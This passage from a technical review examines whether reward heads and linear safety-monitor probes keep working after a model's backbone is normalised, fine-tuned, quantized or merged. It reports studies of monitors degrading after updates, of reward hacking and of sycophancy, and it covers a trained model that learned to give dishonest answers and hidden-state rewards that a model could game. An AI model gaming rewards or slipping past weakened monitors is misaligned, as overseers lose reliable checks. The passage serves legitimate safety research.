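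The researchers also trained each probe five times on different portions of its data. The median cosine between the two least similar weight vectors of the five was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, or 33 to 35 degrees, but the activation patterns agreed at 0.99. The weight vectors must therefore have differed mainly along directions in which the hidden states barely vary, so a turn larger than the one in the toy example may have had little effect on the probes' output.

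Weight on a quiet direction is a risk if the backbone later changes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how such weight arises when a researcher fits a probe by ordinary least squares. Along each principal direction of the data, the fitted weight is the direction's covariance with the target divided by its variance. With $n$ examples, chance alone gives an irrelevant direction a weight of about

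$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v \sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target and $\sigma_v$ that of the hidden states along the direction. As $\sigma_v$ shrinks, the weight grows without limit. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, prevents this.

The researchers tested probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B by swapping the component along the probe's direction between two people and checking whether the model's answer followed. The squared error was 13.7 with the least-squares probe, the same as with no swap, and 7.1 with the ridge probe. They didn't change the model itself, but the algebra suggests that if someone did, even a small shift in the hidden states along a direction in which they had barely varied would be multiplied by a large weight in the least-squares probe. Reward heads are probably less vulnerable to this, because joint training spreads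 the hidden states out along $w$.

### What the final normalisation layer removes

The normalisation layer before the head removes some kinds of movement. RMSNorm, used in Llama-style models, divides each vector by its size, which puts every vector on a sphere of fixed radius, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) sets out. A backbone that tripled all its final vectors would therefore leave the scores unchanged. LayerNorm, the older form used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the vector's own coordinates, so it also removes any movement that adds the same amount to every coordinate. Other shifts still reach the head, even if all texts share them, because LayerNorm averages over the coordinates of one vector and not over texts.

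RMSNorm doesn't remove rotation either. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on this. It rotates the vectors that pass between layers and adjusts the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, which leaves the network's output unchanged. If a backbone were rotated this way, it would predict text just as before, but an old, unadjusted reward head would score a different mixture of features.

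*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next layer's weights can absorb the normalisation layer's learned factors, called gains. For a reward head, this means multiplying each weight by the corresponding gain, so the gains are in effect part of the head. Someone who keeps $w$ but takes the normalisation layer from the new backbone has therefore changed the head.

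Movement perpendicular to the head's weights leaves the score unchanged if it happens after normalisation. If it happens before, it changes the vector's length, and dividing by that length rescales the part the head reads. Suppose a head reads the first coordinate of the vector $(15, 8)$, which has length 17. Ignoring a constant factor, the score is 15/17, or 0.88. If the new backbone raises the second coordinate to 20, the length becomes 25 and the score falls to 0.60.

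Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found the same mechanism in models that predict the next word. Some last-layer neurons write almost entirely to directions that the word-prediction weights barely read. These neurons lengthen the vector, which lowers the model's confidence but leaves its top choice mostly unchanged. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed the effect in GPT-2 Medium by disabling the three strongest such neurons.

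The order of the candidate words survives because one scaling factor applies to all of them. A reward model processes each response separately, so each gets its own factor and the order can change. A rival response with vector $(4, 3)$ would score 0.80, which is lower than the 0.88 above but higher than the 0.60. There is also far more room for the effect in a reward model, because its head reads only one direction. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen nearly unread directions among the 768 in GPT-2 Small.

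### Where in the backbone the score forms

Each layer of the backbone adds its output to a running total. The final vector is the initial word embedding plus, for every layer $\ell$, a contribution $a_\ell$ from attention, which moves information between tokens, and a contribution $m_\ell$ from the MLP, which processes each token separately. Nadaf treats the final normalisation as part of $w$ and splits the score accordingly:

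$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \left( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \right) + b.$$

Stopping the sum at a given layer shows how much of the reward margin has formed by then. Each model was tested on about 695 preference pairs. In Skywork, the margin reached half its final value about 90 per cent of the way through the layers, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, it did so 64 to 78 per cent of the way through on average, depending on the category, and this point varied much more from pair to pair.

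Changes to layers well before the last few may also disturb the head. Nadaf tested a related idea, whether a component's contribution along $w$ predicts its causal effect, by patching, which replaces the component's output on the preferred response with its output on the dispreferred one. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger patching effects. The rank correlation across 64 components averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 units to the margin, more than any other component, yet patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31.

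These correlations come from only three pairs per model, and part of the result may be an artefact. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP changes, but no path can compensate for the last MLP because only normalisation follows it. The patching code copies outputs position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the dispreferred response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its original MLP output. The head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP would have no effect, however much that MLP contributes.

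*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) supports the broader pattern. It found that, in ordinary language models, patching had its strongest effects in early layers (layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5), while the readable signal of a failure formed in later layers.

An early layer can affect the score a great deal while contributing little along $w$, because every later layer computes from its output. We therefore can't tell whether a score has stayed the same by looking at $w$ alone, or at how a change in one layer's weights lines up with $w$. We have to run the same texts through both backbones and compute $w \cdot (h' - h)$ at the head's input, which gives the exact change in score wherever in the network the change began.

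### Editing the head on a fixed backbone

A linear change $A$ beneath a fixed head has the same effect as replacing the head's weights $w$ with $A^{\top}w$, so experiments that edit $w$ directly show how much changing the direction of the weights can matter. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of eight reward models to make them less vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a response earns a high score without being good. The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, many of them on legal questions. Each pair contains a good answer and a flawed one, which might cite an invented court case or leave out a necessary caveat.

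For each reward model, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four kinds of flaw that it handled worst. From about twenty training pairs of each kind, they kept those in which the model scored the flawed answer higher, and averaged the difference between the two hidden states. If $P$ is the projection onto the resulting directions, the edited head is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda P w.$$

Setting the strength $\lambda$ to 1 removes the part of $w$ that lies along those directions. The researchers chose $\lambda$ for each model using validation data, and all eight values were above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. Every edited head therefore penalised what it had previously rewarded. At 2.50, the penalty was 1.5 times as strong as the old reward.

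On held-out pairs with the targeted flaws, the good answer scored higher in an average of 86 per cent of cases, up from 62 per cent. (The paper's text gives the gain as 21.1 points, but its results for the eight models average 24.) The better of two fine-tuning baselines, which trained low-rank adapters beneath a frozen head on at most 942 pairs, reached about 70 per cent. On the other kinds of flaw, the paper's text reports gains for all eight models, but its results show falls of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them.

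Some side effects were larger. On RM-Bench, a separate test, one 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32 to 64 per cent on chat but fell from 36 to 29 per cent on maths. The directions evidently contained some useful information as well as the flaws.

The directions had an average cosine of 0.24 with $w$, against −0.05 when the researchers used all training pairs. The selection guarantees a positive cosine, because a pair qualifies only if $w \cdot (h_{\text{flawed}} - h_{\text{good}})$ is positive, but the researchers take the increase as a sign that the selected pairs isolate what the model wrongly rewards. Removing one direction with a cosine of 0.24 turns $w$ by only 14 degrees, and removing several turns it further. The edits show that even a moderate turn can change many verdicts if it involves directions along which the responses differ.

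In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested which directions to remove. They trained an encoder to measure attributes such as length and confidence from the hidden state $h$, then computed the covariance $C$ between $h$ and each attribute's value $z$. Because $\mathrm{Cov}(w \cdot h, z) = w \cdot C$, removing the part of the head's weights $w$ along $C$ makes the score uncorrelated with the attribute on the texts used to compute $C$. Across five reward models, these edits raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Edits along the paired decoder's directions for the same attributes gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points. The spread of the data again mattered, and the direction that represented an attribute was a poor guide to which direction to remove.

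They also ran the reinforcement learning test that *HARVE* lacks. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 274 words per response on average. Training with an unedited 7-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 331 words, while training with the edited version raised it to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated response quality at 4.29 out of 10 after training with the unedited reward model and 4.53 after training with the edited one.

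In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed directions from the hidden state and left the head unchanged. This is equivalent to editing the head, since $w \cdot (h - \lambda P h) = (w - \lambda P w) \cdot h$. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, it cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

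The method failed on sycophancy, here meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or making some other trade-off. They conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as signals the reward model needs.

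## Fine-tuned backbones

Fine-tuning a backbone changes the hidden states that the old reward head reads, while the head's weights stay the same. Nobody can predict how far those states will move in the direction of the head's weights. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect on linear probes, with seemingly conflicting results. In one, fine-tuning with small adapters caused a large drop in probe performance in more than two fifths of the tests. In the other, performance barely dropped, even though the models had gone through much heavier training.

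### Probes that went stale

Developers can use a linear probe as a safety monitor that flags prompts with a given property. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted four such monitors to each of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The monitors detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe read the hidden state at the prompt's last token, at one of six depths.

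Duan then froze the probes and changed the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization. Three added low-rank adapters, trained for general instruction following, safety, and removing personal information from text, and three more merged those same adapters into the model's weights. The last used QLoRA, which trained a safety adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits. Duan fitted five probes for each setting, using different parts of the training data, and completed 2,520 tests. A "large drop" is a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more.

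| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter attached at run time | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
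| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not. Merging an adapter made almost no difference. Only three of the matched tests showed a large drop in one version but not the other, so the damage comes from the change in the weights rather than from how the software applies it. The higher rate for QLoRA is harder to interpret because it comes from a safety adapter alone, while the other adapter rows average over three kinds of training data. The data may therefore account for part of the gap.

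The rate of large drops varied even more between monitors than between updates. It was 57.1 per cent for personal information, 35.9 per cent for harmful requests, 21.0 per cent for high stakes and 7.9 per cent for refusal. These rates include the quantized models, which produced only 16 of the 768 large drops. Among fine-tuned models alone, the rate must have been at least 82 per cent for personal information and at most 12 per cent for refusal.

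Training a model on a subject doesn't always ruin the probe for it. The refusal monitor held up best even though the safety adapters trained refusal directly, while the personal-information monitor did worst after the privacy adapters trained the handling of personal information. Duan's suggestion, which nobody has tested, is that personal information is a fine surface detail, and that the model may store it along directions where hidden states vary little, which fine-tuning easily displaces.

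AUC also understates the practical loss. The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but at a threshold that allows false alarms on 1 per cent of negative examples, the share of positives it caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

In 42 of the tests, Duan trained a new probe on the changed model. The new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC, so the model usually still encoded the information linearly, but the old probe's weights no longer matched it. The loss is unlikely to come from chance in a single training run, because three safety adapters trained from different random seeds gave median changes within 0.024 of one another. Duan also predicted which probes would fail and repaired outdated ones without labels.

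### Probes that survived

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) starts from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had not yet received chat training. Each has two successors with the same architecture, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by the company DeepSeek. Distillation here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

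The probes separated unsafe prompts from safe ones in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones using the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. Tsatsos tested each probe only on kinds of prompt left out of its training. On the base models, AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. With the same probe weights, AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models.

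The representation had still changed considerably. Tsatsos measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned. It had turned 30.5 to 35.1 degrees in the distilled models and 17.1 to 33.6 degrees in the chat models. Under distillation, 38 directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts.

The transferred probe kept the accuracy it had on the base model, but a probe refitted on the successor beat it in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The classes were slightly easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, and the transferred probe missed some of that improvement. Comparing its accuracy on the two models does not show this small loss.

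### Why a large angle cost so little

Part of the answer is that AUC is a compressed scale near its top. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a separation of 1.99. If a 30-degree rotation reduced the separation to $\cos 30°$, or 87 per cent, of that value, it would be 1.72 and the AUC would still be 0.89.

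On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that refit probes achieved, more than the 82 to 86 per cent predicted from the cosines. The cosine rule assumes that hidden states scatter equally in every direction across prompts, but real hidden states don't.

A toy example shows that an old probe can fall short of the best new one by different amounts even when the angle is the same. In the base model, the average unsafe prompt differs from the average safe one by $(1, 0)$, and the probe is $w = (1, 0)$. In the successor, the difference is $(1, 0.58)$, a turn of 30 degrees. The added component is perpendicular to $w$, so the old probe still measures a gap of 1. Suppose the scatter within each group is 1 along the first coordinate. If it is also 1 along the second, the best new probe reaches a separation of 1.15, and the old one keeps 87 per cent of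 it, the cosine of 30 degrees. If the scatter along the second coordinate is 3, that coordinate helps little, so the best new probe reaches only 1.02 and the old one keeps 98 per cent.

Tsatsos proposes that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, which would explain the pattern, but didn't test this directly. The pattern is also uncertain because it rests on four distilled models, and among the chat models, two probes kept less separation than the cosine predicts.

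### Harm, or the appearance of harm

A probe that only detected alarming words would still work after any change of model, because the words in the prompt stay the same. To test whether the probes did more than this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best of them reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher, so on that benchmark they clearly detected something beyond vocabulary.

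The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, another public test, which contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 655 toxic ones. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the four probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts, but also 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, so they were evidently responding in part to how dangerous a request sounds.

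On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, yet AUC on OR-Bench changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. The order of the scores changed less than their position relative to the cutoff. An unchanged AUC also can't show whether the probe still responded to real danger and dangerous-sounding language in the same proportions, since either one can separate many of the prompts.

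### Which differences could explain the gap

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Chat model | Base model |
| Change | Quantization or a small adapter | Distillation or full chat training |
| Token | Last token of a chat-formatted prompt | Average of the last eight tokens of raw text |
| Layer | Six fixed depths, all counted | Layer that did best on the training prompts |
| Property | Four different ones | Unsafe requests |
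| Test prompts | Held-out part of the same dataset | Kinds of prompt absent from training, plus OR-Bench |
| Main figures | Median change and share of large drops | Average change for each model |

The amount of training can't explain the gap, because distillation on 800,000 examples is a heavier change than a small adapter. The choice of summary figure doesn't fully explain it either. The median loss in Duan's adapter tests was 0.037, about twice the transferred probes' largest average loss on XSTest, which was 0.019 for the distilled Llama model when Tsatsos used one fixed layer. Within that average, though, AUC fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and by 0.062 on prompts about privacy, and both would count as large drops by Duan's rule.

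The choice of property explains much of the difference between the two studies. Duan's refusal monitor used XSTest, as the transfer study did, with the same contrast between unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Its median loss over all updates was only 0.005, so the two studies roughly agree where they overlap. The personal-information monitor, which has no counterpart in the transfer study, accounts for 360 of Duan's 768 large drops. But the harmful-request monitor, which used a different set of prompts, also had large drops in more than a third of its tests, so properties with similar labels may not be similarly stable.

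Selecting the best layer probably isn't the explanation. Tsatsos also tried a simpler readout at every layer of every model. This readout scores prompts along the line between the two group averages, and its largest loss was 0.030.

The effect of token position remains untested. At the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, the model is about to start its reply, and training on replies may alter that state more than the states over the words of the question. Averaging eight tokens may also smooth out disturbances. Tsatsos ran even the chat models on raw text, outside their usual format. Applying both reading methods to the same adapter could settle the matter, but neither study did so.

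How much fine-tuning degrades a probe also depends on the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained chat models on invented documents to give them false beliefs. They then applied truth probes from the unmodified models to statements about which people, companies and products exist. AUC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

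The fine-tuning method also made a difference. With an adapter trained on Qwen's base model and then added to the chat model, AUC fell only to 0.75. These drops may not be entirely due to the old probes, because the directly tuned Qwen model also began to answer that fictional things were real. It gave the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* a 53 per cent chance of existing, up from 3 per cent. A probe that correctly tracked the model's beliefs would also have lost accuracy.

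### When the scored model is also the one in training

In ordinary RLHF, a separate reward model scores the chatbot's responses, and the reward model's backbone stays fixed while the chatbot learns. But a developer can avoid needing a second large network by computing the reward from the chatbot's own hidden states. Every training step then changes both the chatbot's responses and the network used to score them.

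Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects for a penalty that a probe computes. For a reward head, write $\theta$ for the chatbot's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities it gives to responses, and $h_\theta$ for its hidden state at the end of a response. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,(w \cdot h_\theta(x,y))\big].$$

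The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the score of an existing response by moving its hidden state along $w$, which can happen without any improvement to the text.

A developer can remove the second term by blocking the gradient through the score. The readout still drifts, because the first term changes the weights that produce the hidden states. Reading the hidden states from a frozen copy of the model removes the second term and also prevents the drift.

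Fel and colleagues found that the original probe for reward hacking degraded badly when they let the gradient through, even when training succeeded in suppressing the hacking. A refit linear probe could still detect the hacking. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, they compared rewards from a frozen copy of the initial model with rewards from probes they kept updating during training. At equal usefulness, models trained with the frozen copy were less harmful, and their harmfulness was easier to detect.

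In a milder case, researchers preference-trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and penalised it for relying on a fixed sycophancy direction when distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones. The original direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refit probe kept a perfect AUC.

### Two systems that read a frozen model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train a model to correct its own false claims. The student model wrote a retraction or correction, and a probe estimated whether it had dealt with the error. The probes were small attention networks, which combine information from many tokens, rather than linear heads. During training, they read the hidden states that the original Gemma-3-12B-IT produced when run on the student's text, not the student's own hidden states.

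The probes read the frozen model's hidden states to make them harder to evade. The student could not earn reward by rearranging its own hidden states, because the probes did not read those. It could still have found odd text that misled the frozen model, so the reward also depended on whether the text was legible and on topic.

After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the student's own states to pick the best of 32 attempts. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same as with the original model's states. This supports reusing a probe after training, but the test used a single random seed and depended only on which attempt the probes ranked highest. It also provides little evidence about reading the student's states during training, because the reward in this experiment never passed through those states, so training did not directly reward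 distorting them.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) keeps an ordinary reward model and adds a correction to its score. A small two-layer network computes the correction from vectors for the prompt and the response. These vectors come from the next-to-last layer of a frozen copy of the reference policy, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. This copy is separate from both the reward model's backbone and the chatbot being trained.

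Chu gives three reasons for freezing the model. The small network keeps receiving the kind of vectors it learned from, developers can train it separately from the chatbot, and nobody has to extract new vectors from a changing model. The third reason depends on the usual RLHF set-up, in which the reference model already processes every response for the KL penalty. The first rests on the same kind of bound as for a linear head. The correction can change by at most the distance a text's vector has moved, which is zero when the model is frozen, times a constant that limits how steeply the network's output can change.

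Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the correction was 0.002 with the frozen model and 0.087 with the changing one. The resulting chatbots won 90.8 and 87.1 per cent of comparisons, respectively, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model judges the answers. The variance figures don't isolate drift. The frozen version always gives the same correction for a fixed text, so its 0.002 presumably comes from changes in the responses, and some of the 0.087 may too.

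Freezing both the backbone and the reward head ensures that the same text always gets the same score, but the score may stop being a good guide as the chatbot begins to write differently.

### Rankings that hold and cutoffs that fail

Reinforcement learning can also move a readout that plays no part in the reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model was rewarded for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. When that reward was large enough compared with the reward for a correct and justified "underivable", the model learned to call nearly every goal derivable.

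Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe at the last token of the prompt that told derivable goals from underivable ones with 99 per cent accuracy. They then applied it to the trained models without changing its weights or cutoff. The table shows four runs, including those with the lowest and highest probe accuracy among the ten collapsed runs.

| How the run ended | Underivable goals the model answered correctly | Frozen probe, old cutoff | Frozen probe, AUC | Refit probe |
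|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, lowest probe accuracy | 0% | 50.8% | 0.916 | 97.5% |
| Collapsed, highest probe accuracy | 1% | 72.5% | 0.987 | 97.9% |
| Fell, then recovered | 85% | 95.0% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| Stayed honest | 100% | 99.2% | 1.000 | 99.6% |

In the first row, the probe's classifications were barely better than guessing, yet its AUC was above 0.9. In the collapsed runs, most underivable goals had moved above the cutoff of zero, but the two groups' scores remained well apart. Derivable goals averaged between +22 and +27, and underivable goals between +2 and +13. In the runs that ended honest, underivable goals averaged between −9 and −18.

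Underivable goals shifted towards the "derivable" side, matching the answer the model now gave. The probe may always have measured a mixture of whether the goal was derivable and which answer the model was about to give. Before training, the two usually agreed, so fitting the probe did not require separating them. Once the model answered "derivable" every time, only actual derivability still distinguished the two groups of goals. Bottman and Oblomkov's measurements fit this account but don't establish it.

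Reinforcement learning changes hidden states by widely varying amounts. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the hidden states of checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone had cosines of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models. The base probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002, but the hidden states changed too little to show whether the probes would still work after a larger change.

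Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found much more change across public checkpoints of an OLMo 3 model trained with reinforcement learning to write code. Their probe identified which task the prompt had assigned to a given name. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when its weights were frozen, and to 0.792 when it was refitted at each checkpoint. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, far less than the 98 per cent in Duan's tests, so some of the information was apparently no longer available to a linear probe.

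### From probes to reward heads

No published study seems to have tested a fixed reward head on a backbone fine-tuned without it. Related work retrains one part to suit the other. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes a reward model's backbone during reinforcement learning and updates only the head. The fine-tuning baselines in *HARVE* kept the head and trained adapters beneath it, but the training loss passed through that head, so the backbone could adapt to it.

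*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fits new linear probes to the frozen backbones of Llama reward models trained by different methods that use a weaker model's judgements. Probes on one method's backbone were 4.9 points more accurate than probes on another's when tested on a set of preferences absent from training. The paper also warns that a backbone can stay geometrically close to the pretrained model without preserving information about preferences. These results show how much of that information a refit head could recover, but not whether the original head would still work.

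Some of the probe evidence should carry over. Merging an adapter produces the same weights as leaving it attached, apart from rounding, so a reward head should give nearly the same scores either way. Quantization will probably have little effect on most comparisons, but it could reverse close ones, especially in a model with margins as small as ArmoRM's.

Fine-tuning may degrade a reward head more than the probes above, because the head reads from a different position. It reads the end of the response, while nearly all the probes read the prompt. In a small check of twelve tests, Duan found that AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. The head also comes after the final normalisation, which rescales each response separately and can reverse a reward margin. Most of the probes read vectors from before that step, so this rescaling did not affect them.

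A reward head also usually has to rank two answers to the same prompt, which an AUC computed over different prompts doesn't test. A probe could keep a high AUC because dangerous prompts look very different from harmless ones, while a reward head on the same backbone failed to score an otherwise good answer lower for one false sentence. A probe's output can also shift in a way that wouldn't affect a reward head's rankings. The logic-puzzle probe read only the prompt, so its shift depended only on the prompt. A shift of that kind in a reward score would ruin a fixed threshold but cancel out of the margin between two answers to the same prompt.

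The origin of the new backbone's weights may matter most. Tsatsos's probes used a direction that both successors inherited from the base model, while a reward head's direction depends largely on reward training. If a developer continues to fine-tune the head's own backbone, the direction is present at the start, and Duan's adapter tests are a reasonable but imperfect guide to the risk. If the developer instead moves the head to a chat or reasoning model that only shares the same base, the good results for inherited directions give little reason to trust the score.

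## Merged backbones

Merging gives the old head a backbone that has had some reward training, because part of every weight comes from the reward model. How much of that training remains depends on the recipe. Lin and colleagues computed each weight in the transformer layers of their merged model as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}},$$

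where the domain model is a language model tuned on mathematics or programming. They averaged the embeddings of shared tokens in the same way, copied the embedding of any token that only one model had, and kept the reward head as it was.

Both parents descend from the same pretrained LLaMA-2 weights, $\theta_0$. If later training added $\delta_{\text{domain}}$ to those weights in one model and $\delta_{\text{reward}}$ in the other, then

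$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\delta_{\text{domain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{\text{reward}}.$$

The main results use $\lambda = 0.35$. At that value, the merge adds 35 per cent of the domain training and removes 35 per cent of what the reward model learned after pretraining, so a change in the score can come from either the addition or the removal.

### Large gains in maths, small losses elsewhere

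Besides MetaMath, Lin and colleagues merged their reward model with MAmmoTH-7B, another public maths model, and with a programming model they had tuned themselves. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

| Category | Original | With MetaMath | With MAmmoTH | With programming model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 68.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
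| Code | 78.9 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 44.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.9 |

Chat-Hard contains pairs of similar quality and pairs designed to mislead automated judges. The original reward model did worse than guessing on Chat-Hard and Safety, and each of the three merges lowered its accuracy slightly further. The merges share one reward model, so these results aren't independent. When Lin and colleagues merged a reward model built on Mistral, a different 7-billion-parameter language model, with a maths model from the same family, accuracy fell on Safety but rose on Chat-Hard. They point to earlier work in which removing safety examples from reward training improved reasoning, which suggests that safety and reasoning compete.

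A less demanding alternative would be to train the reward model a little more on maths. Lin and colleagues tried this with the small set of maths pairs they had used to choose $\lambda$. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 84.4 to 90.2 per cent, but on RewardBench maths it rose only from 68.2 to 68.7. The set was too small for the reward model to learn much that carried over to other maths problems, whereas the maths models had been trained on far more data.

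### From the reward model to the maths model

Lin and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Accuracy fell when $\lambda$ was large, and they recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5.

At $\lambda = 1$ the transformer layers are the domain model's, and the head is almost all that remains of the reward training. Accuracy falls as $\lambda$ approaches 1, as expected if a reward head reads a direction that reward training largely created.

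The reward margins changed differently from accuracy. In the MAmmoTH merge, the margin on maths pairs first grew and then shrank as $\lambda$ increased. In the programming merge, the margin on code pairs shrank throughout, although accuracy on those pairs was 5.4 points higher at $\lambda = 0.35$ than at 0. An average margin can shrink while accuracy improves. For example, if a merge changes the margins of three pairs from 3, 3 and −0.5 to 1.5, 1.5 and 0.3, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.1, but the number of correctly ranked pairs rises from two to three.

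If a trainer kept the old penalty coefficient $\beta$, the merged model would therefore exert weaker optimisation pressure on code, even though its rankings had improved. Lin and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with any of their merged models, so nobody has seen the effect in practice.

### More accurate means different

The MAmmoTH merge raised accuracy on maths from 68.2 to 85.2 per cent, so at least 17.0 per cent of the pairs changed order. The share could be as high as 46.6 per cent, if the merge corrected every pair that the original model had ranked wrongly (31.8 per cent) and reversed 14.8 per cent that the original had ranked correctly.

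Stable accuracy is even weaker evidence that pairs have kept their order when the accuracy is close to 50 per cent. On Chat-Hard, the fall from 47.6 to 44.7 per cent could mean that anywhere from 2.9 to 92.3 per cent of pairs changed order. The upper figure is extremely unlikely, but the accuracies don't rule it out.

Lin and colleagues examined individual code problems and found that the merge corrected errors involving arithmetic, strings and bit operations, but also reversed four correct verdicts, two of them about lists and sorting.

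*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) counted how many answers differed between versions of a model, though not a reward model. The model, Laya, has 421 million parameters and answers multiple-choice questions in one pass without writing text. Two copies trained by the same recipe from different random seeds had almost the same accuracy, about 92 per cent on average, but disagreed on 9.5 per cent of answers. Averaging four specialist versions of Laya raised accuracy on English questions by 1.7 points over the general version and changed 8.8 per cent of all test answers.

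So a claim that a merged reward model is better and a claim that it still measures the same thing need separate evidence.

### Has the score kept its meaning?

The most favourable reading of the maths result is that the head still scores quality, and the merged backbone is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The RewardBench maths pairs are weak evidence for this, because each one compares a correct reference solution with a wrong solution written by GPT-4. The head could rank these pairs correctly by favouring the style of reference solutions, and a model tuned on worked solutions may have learned a good deal about that style.

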